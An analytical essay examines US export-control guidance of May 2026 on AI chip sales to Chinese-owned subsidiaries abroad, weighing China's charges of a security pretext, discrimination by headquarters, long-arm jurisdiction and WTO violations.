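### Chips already in data centres

BIS wrote that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators of data centers" who otherwise followed the export rules to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing advanced chips.

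They needed this reassurance because General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to use, store, service or otherwise deal in an item they know was exported in violation of the rules. Without relief, a Malaysian data centre operator that learned its servers had been exported without a required licence could break American law by keeping them running. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* interprets the passage to mean that operators can continue their work without violating the prohibition.

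BIS did not define "bona fide operators", and it can withdraw the relief at any time. Baker McKenzie advises operators to keep checking their obligations as they take on customers or add capacity. The passage doesn't protect the exporter who sold the servers or allow the subsidiary to order more. FDD wanted BIS to do the opposite and start revoking Chinese firms' access to chips they had obtained unlawfully.

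BIS referred exporters to § 764.5, the procedure for voluntary self-disclosure. A company that finds it may have broken the rules can report itself, and BIS can then be more lenient when setting a penalty. Greenberg Traurig suggests that BIS may expect exporters to review past sales and may soon pay more attention to enforcement.

Both passages fit BIS's position that the requirement never lapsed. If the earlier sales had been legal, exporters would have had nothing to disclose and data centres would have had no violation to worry about. This is only moderate evidence, though, because agencies often mention self-disclosure as a matter of routine, and a regulator introducing a new restriction might also reassure people who already own the goods. The data centre passage does show that BIS thought some operators might have unlicensed chips and was unwilling to make them bear the consequences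 of a year of unclear policy.

### What this does to the ministry's complaint

Xinhua put "regulatory loopholes" in quotation marks. Beijing presumably sees a Chinese subsidiary buying servers in Malaysia as ordinary trade, and calling it a loophole would concede that Washington has a right to stop it. BIS would also reject the word, because in its view the sales always needed a licence.

The ministry's case is stronger if the guidance closed a loophole. If Chinese subsidiaries could lawfully buy Blackwell chips until 31 May, Washington imposed a new restriction just over two weeks after Trump's visit to Beijing, and the ministry could fairly cite it as new evidence of abuse. If BIS had merely failed to enforce a clear rule, Chinese companies lost nothing they were entitled to under American law.

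If the original policy was ambiguous, the ministry could make a smaller but fairly good complaint, which He Yongqian did not raise. Companies plan data centres years ahead. BIS announced a policy in general terms, left buyers and sellers to guess at its limits for a year, and then explained it on a Sunday with immediate effect. A Chinese company that had ordered servers in good faith could reasonably object to that, even if it accepted that the United States may control its own chips.

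She also didn't mention the one way the guidance may have tightened the rule. Under the 2023 version, an exporter needed a licence only if it knew that the buyer had a Chinese headquarters or parent. The version in § 742.6 has no such condition. Hogan Lovells points out that BIS can now pursue an exporter under strict liability, without having to prove that the exporter knew.

BIS wrote that stricter text in January 2025 but dropped enforcement two days before exporters had to comply, so they didn't have to follow it in practice until BIS revived it for Chinese-owned buyers in May 2026. Little has changed since 2023 for an exporter who knows that its Malaysian customer belongs to a large Chinese company. But an exporter who can't trace a customer's ownership now takes a legal risk that it didn't take in 2023, and may turn the customer away.

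## The charge that national security is a pretext

In Xinhua's English, He Yongqian said that the United States abuses export controls "in the name of national security". A critic could mean several things by that:

- Selling AI chips to Chinese companies does not affect American security.
- It does affect American security, but the controls go much further than they need to.
- The United States mainly wants to keep an economic lead, and cites security because that is easier to defend.

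The ministry can accuse the United States of "abuse" and still accept that it has some security interest, because a power that can be abused also has a proper use. A government can abuse a power by going too far or by using it for the wrong purpose, so the ministry's wording leaves open whether it is accusing Washington of overreach or of an economic motive.

The charge of "overstretching" national security is more definite. The Chinese verb, 泛化, means to generalise something too far, which implies that the concept has a proper, narrower meaning. The charge is therefore about overreach rather than motive. She did not use the verb on 4 June, but other Chinese officials used it before and after that date. *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022) reported a similar complaint about "over-generalizing" in December 2022. In November 2026 BIS extended its controls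 to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun then accused Washington of overstretching national security and unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The accusation of suppressing an industry comes close to alleging an economic motive.

Beijing made its fullest argument in a complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022. China (2022) wrote that export controls should promote global security and respect non-proliferation commitments, conceding that governments may restrict some exports for security reasons. It then accused the United States of both overreach and an economic motive, saying that Washington misused its controls to weaken other countries' technology and preserve its own advantage.

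### The American security case

BIS gave no security reasons in its guidance of 31 May, but it had given them in earlier rules. When it introduced the chip controls in October 2022, it cited China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and its intelligence work and surveillance of Chinese citizens, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. In the 2023 rule that created the headquarters test, BIS argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons, and that China wants such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The Washington Times (2023) quoted a BIS statement that listed more mundane uses, such as faster and more accurate military decisions, planning and logistics. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS added AI's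 support for cyber operations to its reasons, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Multiple Rules Targeting Technology Sector* explains.

These arguments concern military uses of AI, but many of the companies that want the chips offer online shopping, video and chatbots. The American case therefore also depends on the claim that computing power or trained models can pass from a civilian company to the military. This is plausible, since the same servers can train a shopping assistant one month and a targeting system the next, and an exporter shipping to Malaysia has little chance of finding out. That risk is a good reason to control sales to companies with no known military ties, but a weaker reason to refuse nearly all such sales.

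Washington also argues more broadly that its lead in computing is itself a security interest. The Export Control Reform Act says that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing, and BIS cited that passage in 2023. In its January 2026 rule on H200 sales, BIS referred to the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and said the conditions on those sales would help ensure that the buyer's country did not end up with more advanced computing capability than the United States. On this view, Washington has a reason to refuse chips even to a Chinese company with no link to the army, because the control is meant to leave Chinese AI developers with less computing power than American ones.

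"Pretext" is a poor description of American policy, because a pretext is a false reason that hides the real one, and Congress wrote the aim of staying ahead into the statute. "Overstretching" describes the disagreement much better, since the two governments differ over whether staying ahead in a general-purpose technology counts as national security.

The argument that industrial strength counts as a national security concern is fairly strong for AI. Military power depends on a country's industry in the long run, and a government that waits for a specific weapon to appear may have lost its lead by then. But the argument has no obvious limit, because almost any successful industry makes a rival richer, and a richer rival can afford a bigger army. The Act itself partly reflects this reasoning. A passage that China quoted in its complaint says that American leadership depends on Americans being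 competitive in world markets.

### Evidence of an economic aim

Beijing can quote many American statements to support this charge. In its complaint, China cited a September 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser. Sullivan said that the United States had previously tried to keep a relative advantage over competitors in key technologies, but should now keep as large a lead as possible in some of them, including advanced logic and memory chips. China also quoted his remark that export controls can be more than a preventive tool, but left out that he was talking about sanctions on Russia. That remark is therefore weaker evidence than the one about the lead.

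Similar statements continued under the Trump administration. After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rule on remote access in November 2026, John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, said the rule would strengthen national security law and "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said the United States was committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology. The agency's standing mission statement, at the foot of the page, includes advancing "economic objectives".

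Outside government, FDD (2025) argued that China's use of AI threatened American security by speeding up military modernisation "while enhancing its economic prowess". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) described the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies have for both military and civilian AI.

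These quotations show that many Americans want an economic lead as well as a military one, and Moolenaar named both in one sentence. Wanting an economic lead does not prove that the security reason is insincere.

US actions are better evidence of a pretext. Under the January 2026 policy, the United States agreed to license H200 chips for China, and the president wanted a quarter of the revenue, as Morgan Lewis notes. The licences alone are consistent with a security policy, because the H200 is a generation behind Blackwell and a government that wants to stay ahead can allow sales of older chips while holding back the best. The demand for revenue is much harder to explain on security grounds, because paying the US Treasury does not make a chip less useful to an army.

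Under the same policy, BIS remained stricter with Chinese-owned data centres abroad than with those in China. This difference supports the charge of overreach, at least for chips in the H200's class. It has little bearing on Blackwell, the chip in dispute in June, because BIS kept that chip out of China as well.

Some evidence also counts against an economic motive, or at least a simple one. The controls cost American companies a lot of business, including billions of dollars for Nvidia. In 2023 a member of Congress forwarded BIS a constituent's warning that the 2022 rules were too broad and that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared concerns about putting American companies at a disadvantage and wanted the controls to be as focused as possible. A government that only wanted to help its chip industry would let Nvidia sell Blackwell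 chips to anyone who could pay. If Washington has an economic aim, it is to protect the American lead in AI, even at the chip industry's expense.

China's complaint also makes a more general charge of overreach. According to China, the American control list has about 2,800 items, roughly 1,000 more than international agreements cover. This is weak evidence. Many governments have to agree on an international list, so it will tend to be shorter than the list of any one government with advanced technology to protect. The number of items also doesn't show whether AI chips belong on either list.

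### Export controls in WTO law

He Yongqian also said that American controls damage the "international economic and trade order". The phrase is vague, but the closest thing to a legal code for that order is the WTO agreements, which bind both countries. The most relevant is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers trade in goods.

Article XI:1 of the GATT bans nearly all export restrictions other than duties and taxes, and it mentions export licences by name. A licence requirement with a presumption of denial very likely breaches the article unless an exception applies.

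Under the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I:1, a country that gives an advantage to goods going to one place must give the same advantage to similar goods going to any WTO member. BIS seems to break this rule too when it requires a licence to ship a chip to China but not to Germany. But Article I:1 compares destinations, and the headquarters rule distinguishes between a Malaysian-owned buyer and a Chinese-owned buyer that are both in Malaysia. Beijing's claim of discrimination is therefore weaker in WTO law for sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad than for sales to China itself.

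The United States relies on Article XXI, the security exception, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials, or to arms or goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or be taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

In 2019 a WTO panel, hearing a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over goods in transit, held that panels can decide for themselves whether those circumstances exist. It left governments wide freedom to define their security interests, but required them to act in good faith and to show at least a plausible link between the measure and the interest. In December 2022 other panels rejected American security defences of steel and aluminium tariffs and of a labelling rule for goods from Hong Kong. The Hong Kong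 panel said that an emergency means something like a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between countries.

Under the panels' interpretation, the chip controls would be somewhat hard to justify. The US could argue that the chips indirectly supply China's military, which is plausible for some buyers but much less so for every company with a Chinese parent. It would also struggle to show that relations had nearly broken down, since the president had made a state visit to Beijing the month before and a trade truce was in force.

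The United States rejects the panels' reading. USTR (2025), the office of the US Trade Representative, told WTO members that only a government can judge what its security interests are, whether they are essential and what it needs to do to protect them. In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), the United States asks members to adopt this as the official interpretation. Under the proposal, as quoted in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), a trade law blog post, a panel would only "note the invocation".

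The American position is at least consistent. In 2020 South Korea asked for a WTO panel on Japan's export controls on chipmaking materials. The United States, an ally of both countries, said the matter was not suitable for WTO adjudication to the extent that Japan had acted for security reasons, according to antidumping.vn's *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries*.

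But under this position, almost nothing stops a government from calling ordinary trade protection a security measure. South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) warns of a "zone of immunity for industrial policy". The Biden administration offered a partial answer in December 2024, when it proposed that countries hurt by a security measure bring a "non-violation" claim. Under such a claim, the country that took the measure keeps it, and the country that lost trade gets some compensating adjustment. The security section of the new proposal does not mention this remedy, and the blog post raises the question of whether the Trump administration still accepts it.

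The ministry's charge is therefore reasonable as a legal claim, though it depends on a reading of Article XXI that the United States has never accepted. USTR has also given some support to the broader charge by calling the most-favoured-nation principle unsuitable for this era and writing that "trading nations must be able to treat different trading partners differently". Beijing could fairly say this shows that the United States is trying to change the trade order, although USTR blames countries with non-market economic systems for undermining it first.

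### China's case at the WTO

China has already made part of this argument at the WTO. On 12 December 2022 it opened a dispute (DS615) over the October 2022 US chip controls, calling them disguised and politically motivated restrictions on trade. It cited Articles I:1 and XI:1 of the GATT, along with agreements on services, investment and intellectual property. The complaint covers any later change or extension of the controls, so Beijing could argue that it covers the headquarters rule.

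China's case also includes claims under Article X of the GATT, which requires governments to publish trade rules promptly and administer them in a uniform, impartial and reasonable way. China pointed out that Nvidia had to get licences for certain chips from 26 August 2022, weeks before BIS published the October rule. These claims also fit the events of 2025 and 2026 well. BIS left exporters unsure for a year whether Chinese subsidiaries abroad needed licences, while an Nvidia official said the company had already received its answer by letter. Beijing could make that complaint without proving anything about American motives, although Washington would presumably invoke Article XXI against it as well.

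*China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* reported that the Commerce Ministry called legal action a necessary way to defend China's interests and said the American curbs "threatened the stability of the global industrial supply chains". He Yongqian repeated the ministry's argument about supply chains in June 2026, nearly three and a half years later.

The United States agreed to consultations but not to a panel ruling. Taiwan, whose chip companies earned 26% of the industry's global revenue in 2021, asked to join the consultations. Pagán (2023), then the US ambassador to the WTO, accepted the request but said that WTO dispute settlement could not review or resolve questions of national security.

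The WTO listed the case as "in consultations" at the end of 2022. A complainant can usually request a panel after 60 days, but China does not appear to have done so, and no panel has ruled on the controls. China had little to gain from a panel because the WTO's Appellate Body had no members to hear appeals. Washington could have appealed a defeat and left the case unresolved indefinitely, as it did with the steel and Hong Kong rulings. Still, China has had years to test its claim that the controls violate trade law, and its spokesperson did not mention the case in June 2026.

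### China's own security controls

China restricts exports on security grounds too. On 25 June, three weeks after He Yongqian's reply, MOFCOM (2026) cited national security and non-proliferation to explain why it had banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American entities. In the same sentence, it said that it was responding to Washington's list of "Chinese military companies". An obvious objection is that Beijing relies on the same justification that it calls an abuse when Washington uses it.

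The ministry replied that its measures were defensive because the United States had acted first and China had "no choice but to take countermeasures". It also said that the American companies it had targeted were all military-related. A ban on ten named entities is much narrower than a rule that covers every company with a Chinese parent, so Beijing can condemn American overreach without condemning its own ban.

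The defensive argument is hard to reconcile with the security one, however. If the ten entities are dangerous because they work for the American military, they would be just as dangerous if Washington had never published its list. If China banned the exports in response to the list, it used a security control to put pressure on another government. Both countries had done something similar in the autumn 2025 truce, a trade deal in which China suspended its new rare earth controls for a year and the United States did the same with its affiliates rule. Each had defended its measure on national security grounds.

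The charge against Washington may still be true, but China's own controls on rare earths give Beijing a reason not to press it too far at the WTO. If a panel read Article XXI strictly enough to condemn the American chip controls, other countries could cite the ruling as a precedent against China's.

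## The charge of discrimination: control by headquarters instead of location

He Yongqian's second demand on 4 June was for Washington to stop "discriminatory measures" against China. She did not say which measures she meant or what made them discriminatory, but she was most likely referring to the headquarters rule. Under the guidance of 31 May, an exporter needed a US licence to sell Blackwell servers to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia, but not to a Malaysian-owned company there.

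### Destination, recipient and use

An export control can depend on where an item is going, who will receive it or what the recipient will do with it. BIS has used all three for advanced computing. Its October 2022 rule required licences for AI chips going to China or Macau, whoever the buyer was. A separate control covers items that will go into a supercomputer in China, so it depends on use as well as place.

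The headquarters rule depends on who receives the chips. The exporter needs a licence regardless of what its Chinese-owned customer plans to do with them. BIS called the rule an "end-use control" in 2023, but in its guidance of 31 May it used the more accurate term "end-user control".

Ownership also affected how BIS treated licence applications. In 2023 it began requiring licences for chips going to some countries from which it feared buyers would divert them to China. Where the destination was outside D:5, the arms-embargoed group, BIS presumed it would approve most buyers but refuse any in the same country whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a D:5 country or Macau.

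A Chinese company also can't avoid the rule by operating in a country allied with the US. BIS specified in 2023 that the requirement applies even in Country Groups A:5 and A:6, which include Germany and Japan.

### Two neighbours in Johor

Suppose two companies in the same industrial park in Johor each order Blackwell servers in June 2026. A Malaysian conglomerate owns one and a Chinese internet group owns the other. Both want to run a shopping chatbot for customers in Southeast Asia, and neither is on a US blacklist. The argument that Washington discriminates goes like this:

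1. The two companies want the same chips, in the same place, for the same use.
2. BIS requires a licence for the sale to the Chinese-owned company and starts from refusal. It enforces no such requirement for the other sale.
3. The only reason for the difference is where each parent company has its headquarters.
4. The location of a parent's headquarters has no bearing on the risk that the control is meant to reduce.
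5. It is discriminatory to treat two companies differently for a reason that has no bearing on the purpose of the rule.
6. The headquarters rule therefore discriminates against the Chinese-owned company.

The description of the two orders matches the rule as BIS enforced it in June, and the definition of discrimination is fair. The disagreement is over whether the location of a parent company's headquarters matters.

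Zhou Mi, of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, made a version of this argument before the ministry did. According to CCPIT's *Washington moves to block Chinese firms located outside China* (2026), a reprint of a Global Times article, Zhou said that treating companies differently "simply because" they are headquartered in China goes against multilateral trade principles and has no firm legal or economic basis. The article says that Chinese experts called the restrictions "targeted and discriminatory". It also cites Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who objected to Washington's continued tightening of controls rather than to unequal treatment.

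By writing "simply", Zhou assumes that headquarters are irrelevant, but gives no argument for this in the article. Zhou's legal claim is also doubtful, because the most-favoured-nation rule covers discrimination based on where goods go, not on who owns the buyers.

### Washington's answers

BIS gave its main answer in 2023, when it explained that Chinese companies could otherwise train their models on servers in other countries. A company can move its servers much more easily than it can change its owner. If the control stopped at the Chinese border, a Chinese cloud company could register a subsidiary in Johor, rent a hall there and fill it with chips that it could not buy for Shanghai. The chips would stay in Malaysia, but the company could send the finished model to Beijing. The expansion of Chinese firms into Southeast Asian data centres shows that the worry was realistic.

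A parent company can also direct what its subsidiary computes, because it appoints the managers, sets the budget and can tell them which models to train. The Malaysian conglomerate's chatbot company has no Chinese owner who could do that.

These answers show that the location of a company's headquarters is relevant if one accepts the purpose of the control. If Washington is entitled to limit the computing power of Chinese AI developers in general, it makes sense to count the computers they own abroad. But if it is entitled only to keep chips from the Chinese military, ownership by a Chinese internet group is much weaker evidence of a risk. The charge of discrimination therefore depends a good deal on the dispute about national security.

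Even if the location of a company's headquarters is relevant, it can be a crude test. The licence requirement by itself only gives BIS a chance to examine the sale. The ministry's complaint would be stronger if it were aimed at the presumption of denial, which is harder to justify because officials start from refusal even if the company can show that it runs a shopping chatbot and will accept inspections. BIS was willing to review H200 sales to China itself case by case in January 2026, so it could presumably do the same for some sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

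Washington can also reply that the rule covers every D:5 country and Macau, so a Russian company's subsidiary in Malaysia faces the same requirement. This is true but a weak defense, because nearly all of the burden falls on China. When BIS explained in 2023 whom it wanted to reach, it gave the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China. Among companies from the covered places, only Chinese ones are known for wanting tens of thousands of Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. The rule is broad because BIS used an existing list of countries instead of writing one for Chinese AI companies.

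In November 2026 BIS added another distinction based on ownership. According to Morrison Foerster, its new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts sales to qualifying buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the seller reports them. Sellers now need a licence to supply the Malaysian-owned company in Johor too, but may not need one to supply an American-owned company in the same park.

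That narrows the gap between the Chinese-owned company and its Malaysian neighbour, but it puts both at a disadvantage to an American competitor. BIS cited the risk of diversion. US authorities can inspect and punish an American parent more easily, which is a real security reason for the exclusion. The exclusion also favours American cloud companies, so the November rule gives Beijing a better example of discrimination than it had in June.

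### Where the test is unclear

Control by headquarters depends on the meaning of "headquartered" and "ultimate parent company". The export regulations put specially defined terms in double quotation marks, and the 2023 rule does this for "knowledge" but not for "headquartered". BIS did not supply a test in its guidance of 31 May, and its 17 June answer to a follow-up question was about product codes. Exporters therefore had to rely on the ordinary meaning of "headquartered", which is clear for most companies but unclear for some notable ones.

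The regulation requires an exporter to get a licence to ship AI chips to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia. A chain of holding companies between the two makes no difference, because BIS looks at the company at the top. Where that top company is registered should not matter either. Alibaba's, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou.

Some Chinese technology firms have moved their headquarters abroad to reach more customers and reduce their exposure to geopolitics, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The headquarters rule does not apply to a company that has moved from China to Singapore, provided the move is real and no Chinese company owns it. The rule does not depend on where the company was founded or on its founders' citizenship. It would still apply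 to a company that moved to Hong Kong, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

Whether a company has really moved its headquarters is harder to judge. It might register an office in Singapore while its chief executive, board and most of its engineers stay in Beijing. BIS would probably look at where the executives run the business, since otherwise a company could avoid the rule by renting an office abroad. But the 2023 and 2026 texts don't include this test, and an exporter who guesses wrong may break the law.

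Beijing may keep its influence over a company that moves its headquarters abroad, as it did with the AI company Manus. Manus had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore before its founders sold it to Meta. Beijing still forced them to unwind the sale, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports. On 1 June 2026, the day after the US guidance, China's State Council published regulations that give it more power in such cases. From 1 July, they bar investors from taking restricted technology, know-how or data out of the country under the guise of foreign investment.

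This case supports Washington's view that a company's address abroad is a poor guide to who can control it. It also exposes a weakness in the American test, because a company like Manus could fall outside the headquarters rule while Beijing still had power over its founders. The case makes the Chinese complaint slightly awkward too, because Beijing also looked past the company's headquarters when it had a reason to, though it can argue that it was protecting technology developed in China.

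BIS can avoid this problem by blacklisting companies by name. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed even though it is based in Singapore, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). BIS must identify each company, but exporters don't have to work out where a company has its headquarters.

If a Malaysian data-centre operator with Chinese customers owns the chips and rents out time on them, the recipient is Malaysian, and the headquarters rule did not require a licence in June. That changes if the operator is only a stand-in for a Chinese buyer. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips at a Johor data centre on behalf of Alibaba. "On behalf of" could describe an ordinary cloud contract, or an arrangement in which Alibaba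 chose the chips, paid for them and was their only user. An exporter who knew of the second arrangement would have had good reason to think that the chips were really for Alibaba.

The regulation did not say where one arrangement becomes the other. The November rule avoids much of this difficulty by applying the headquarters test to the data centre's customers as well. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. About 570 chips at the January rule's limit would reach that figure, as would a smaller number of Blackwells.

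Suppose a Chinese fund owns 20% of a Singaporean data-centre company and local investors own the rest. A 20% shareholder is not normally a parent, so the headquarters rule probably doesn't apply. The case is harder if a Chinese group owns 45% of the shares and has the right to appoint most of the directors. The group then controls the company in practice, but the regulation does not specify whether that makes it the parent.

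The 2025 affiliates rule, which BIS suspended under the truce, sets an ownership threshold of 50% and adds together the stakes of all restricted owners, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* explains. Two blacklisted companies with 30% each would bring a third company under that rule. The headquarters rule has neither a percentage nor a method of adding stakes. A fixed threshold would be easier for exporters to apply, but a Chinese group would then know exactly how far to reduce its stake to avoid the rule.

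Lawyers have responded by telling exporters to investigate more. Rosenbaum and Levitt recommend thorough checks on the corporate structure and headquarters of both customers and end users. Greenberg Traurig advises exporters to identify a customer's parent company and where it is headquartered before shipping anything. A cautious exporter may decide that a customer with any visible Chinese link is not worth the trouble. The unclear wording would then harm companies that the rule doesn't cover, which is a fair objection even if the headquarters test is sound in principle.

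### How US law reaches a sale in Malaysia

Chinese officials call this kind of control "long-arm jurisdiction". A government normally regulates what happens on its territory and what its citizens and companies do. If a Singaporean reseller sells servers to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia, neither party is American and the goods never enter the United States, but Washington claims authority over the sale because of the goods themselves.

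American-made goods stay under US export rules when they change hands abroad, but factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips. For these, BIS relies on its foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made items that are the "direct product" of certain American technology or software. It also covers items made in a plant that is itself such a product, or whose essential equipment is such a product. Chip factories depend heavily on American software and machinery, so an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan can fall under the rule without ever entering the United States.

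The rule also has to apply to the destination. In 2023 BIS applied the version for advanced chips to certain countries, and to the whole world if the chip was going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. According to a note, such a company only had to be a party to the transaction, such as the purchaser or an intermediate recipient. For a Taiwanese-made chip going to Johor, ownership could therefore determine both whether this rule gave Washington authority over the sale and whether the seller needed a licence.

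In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed that distinction when its *AI Diffusion Rule* extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to "any location worldwide". Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this part when it formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026.

Washington can defend applying its rules abroad as a condition of using American technology. Nobody has to make chips with American tools, and a company that does knows that restrictions come with them. This argument is stronger for a large chip factory than for a reseller several sales later, who may have agreed to nothing and whose own government may consider the sale legal. US officials also can't enter a warehouse in Johor on their own authority to stop the sale. Their power comes mostly from the reseller's wish to buy more American technology in the future. China's criticism of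 such rules is inconsistent, since its own rare-earth controls of October 2025, now suspended, also claimed authority over some goods made abroad.

The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction is separate from the complaint about discrimination. If BIS required a licence for every buyer abroad, it would treat the two companies in Johor alike but extend its jurisdiction further. Controlling only shipments from American ports would narrow its jurisdiction, but BIS would still treat the companies differently if it kept the headquarters test.

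### What Malaysia and Singapore said

The governments of the countries where the subsidiaries operate have the most direct interest in American control over these sales. Neither Malaysia nor Singapore appears to have responded publicly to the guidance of 31 May, but their statements before and after it suggest that both wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington without adopting its headquarters test as their own policy.

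Singapore set out its position in February 2025, after reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek might have obtained controlled Nvidia chips through intermediaries there. Its trade ministry said it expected American companies such as Nvidia to comply with US export controls and Singaporean law, according to The Star's *Nvidia-Deepseek* (2025). In *Circular 01 2025* (2025), Singapore Customs told traders to check US restrictions and get legal advice where necessary, but also promised to support access to leading technology "for legitimate companies operating here". This wording refers to where a company operates and whether it behaves lawfully, so a Chinese-owned company could qualify.

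Malaysia went further in July 2025 and required permits to export US-origin AI chips. The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports* (2025) reports that traders must give 30 days' notice before such chips leave or pass through the country, and that the trade ministry firmly opposes attempts to get around export controls. This helps Washington stop smuggling from Malaysia to China, but it doesn't affect a Chinese subsidiary that keeps its servers in Johor, because the chips don't leave the country.

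Malaysian ministers spoke more openly after BIS issued its November rule, which affected Malaysian companies as well as Chinese ones. Malaysia had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), and some of the projects depended on demand from Chinese AI firms. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data-centre operators should comply with the new restrictions (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The government also asked Washington to clarify the restrictions and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). Within a week, officials were advising operators not to host or serve Megaspeed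 and six other companies on US blacklists.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim came closest to the Chinese position on 1 December. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on where US companies could export the chips they produced in Malaysia, but would not agree to similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was defending the right of Chinese companies to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. Malaysia can protect that right by refusing to restrict Chinese investors, but it cannot give them a right to buy Nvidia's chips, because the seller still needs a licence from BIS.

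## The harm to Chinese companies and to chip supply chains

On 4 June He Yongqian also said that American export controls had seriously harmed Chinese companies and seriously shaken the chip industry's supply chains. The controls as a whole have clearly deprived Chinese AI companies of a lot of computing power, but there is little sign that the guidance of 31 May deprived them of much more. The evidence that either the guidance or the wider controls seriously damaged supply chains is weak.

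### Four ways around the ban on Blackwell chips

In June 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Blackwell chips for use in China had four other ways to access them.

| Route | Owner of the chips | Status in June 2026 | Effect of the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase by a foreign subsidiary | the Chinese group | the seller needs a licence | BIS confirmed that it enforces this |
| Purchase by a local partner | the partner | no enforced licence requirement, unless the partner is only a stand-in | none |
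| Remote access | a cloud company | legal for most customers and uses | none |
| Smuggling into China | a buyer in China | illegal under US rules | none |

The guidance therefore dealt only with purchases by Chinese-owned buyers. It also left alone the chips that such buyers already had in data centres.

Renting was the most important route that stayed open. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes these rentals as "perfectly legal", even when the data centre is in the United States. Tan suggests that Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. Renting also had no quota, unlike purchases of the older H200. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, points out that a Chinese company could rent as many Blackwells as it could find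 and pay for.

For ordinary commercial work, Chinese firms could rent Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia or Thailand until the US restricted remote access in November 2025, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). But in May 2025, BIS had warned that it might blacklist foreign companies that trained AI models for Chinese-headquartered clients if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS could do this even if nobody had broken an export rule.

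ByteDance's project with Aolani Cloud in Malaysia shows how a partner can buy chips with one customer in mind. Aolani would own and operate the roughly 36,000 B200 chips, according to a summary of the Wall Street Journal's report by the news aggregator Particle.news. The project would cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani's existing hardware was worth around $100 million. A company that small would be unlikely to place such an order without a large customer already lined up. Nvidia nevertheless said that such arrangements, with a cloud company it had vetted, complied with US controls.

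### How many chips subsidiaries bought

Reports on the guidance often say that Chinese subsidiaries bought "hundreds of thousands" of advanced chips between May 2025 and May 2026. That estimate comes from one unnamed chip industry source, whom Freifeld and Potkin described in their Reuters story as having deep knowledge of the supply chain. They wrote that the total was unclear, and did not explain how the source had arrived at the estimate or which companies, countries and chip models it covered. The early version of the story that NTD carried says only that the number is unclear.

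Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) credited the estimate to a South China Morning Post source. The newspaper had probably run the Reuters story, so the source is most likely the same person Reuters cited.

Purchases by subsidiaries can't explain much of the 366% increase in shipments to Malaysia, although the same article suggests they could. The increase was recorded in March 2025, two months before BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The figure comes from Taiwanese trade statistics, which Tom's Hardware had reported the year before the article. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia that month, up from $402 million in March 2024. The article describes these as AI chip shipments, but "computer systems" is a broader category.

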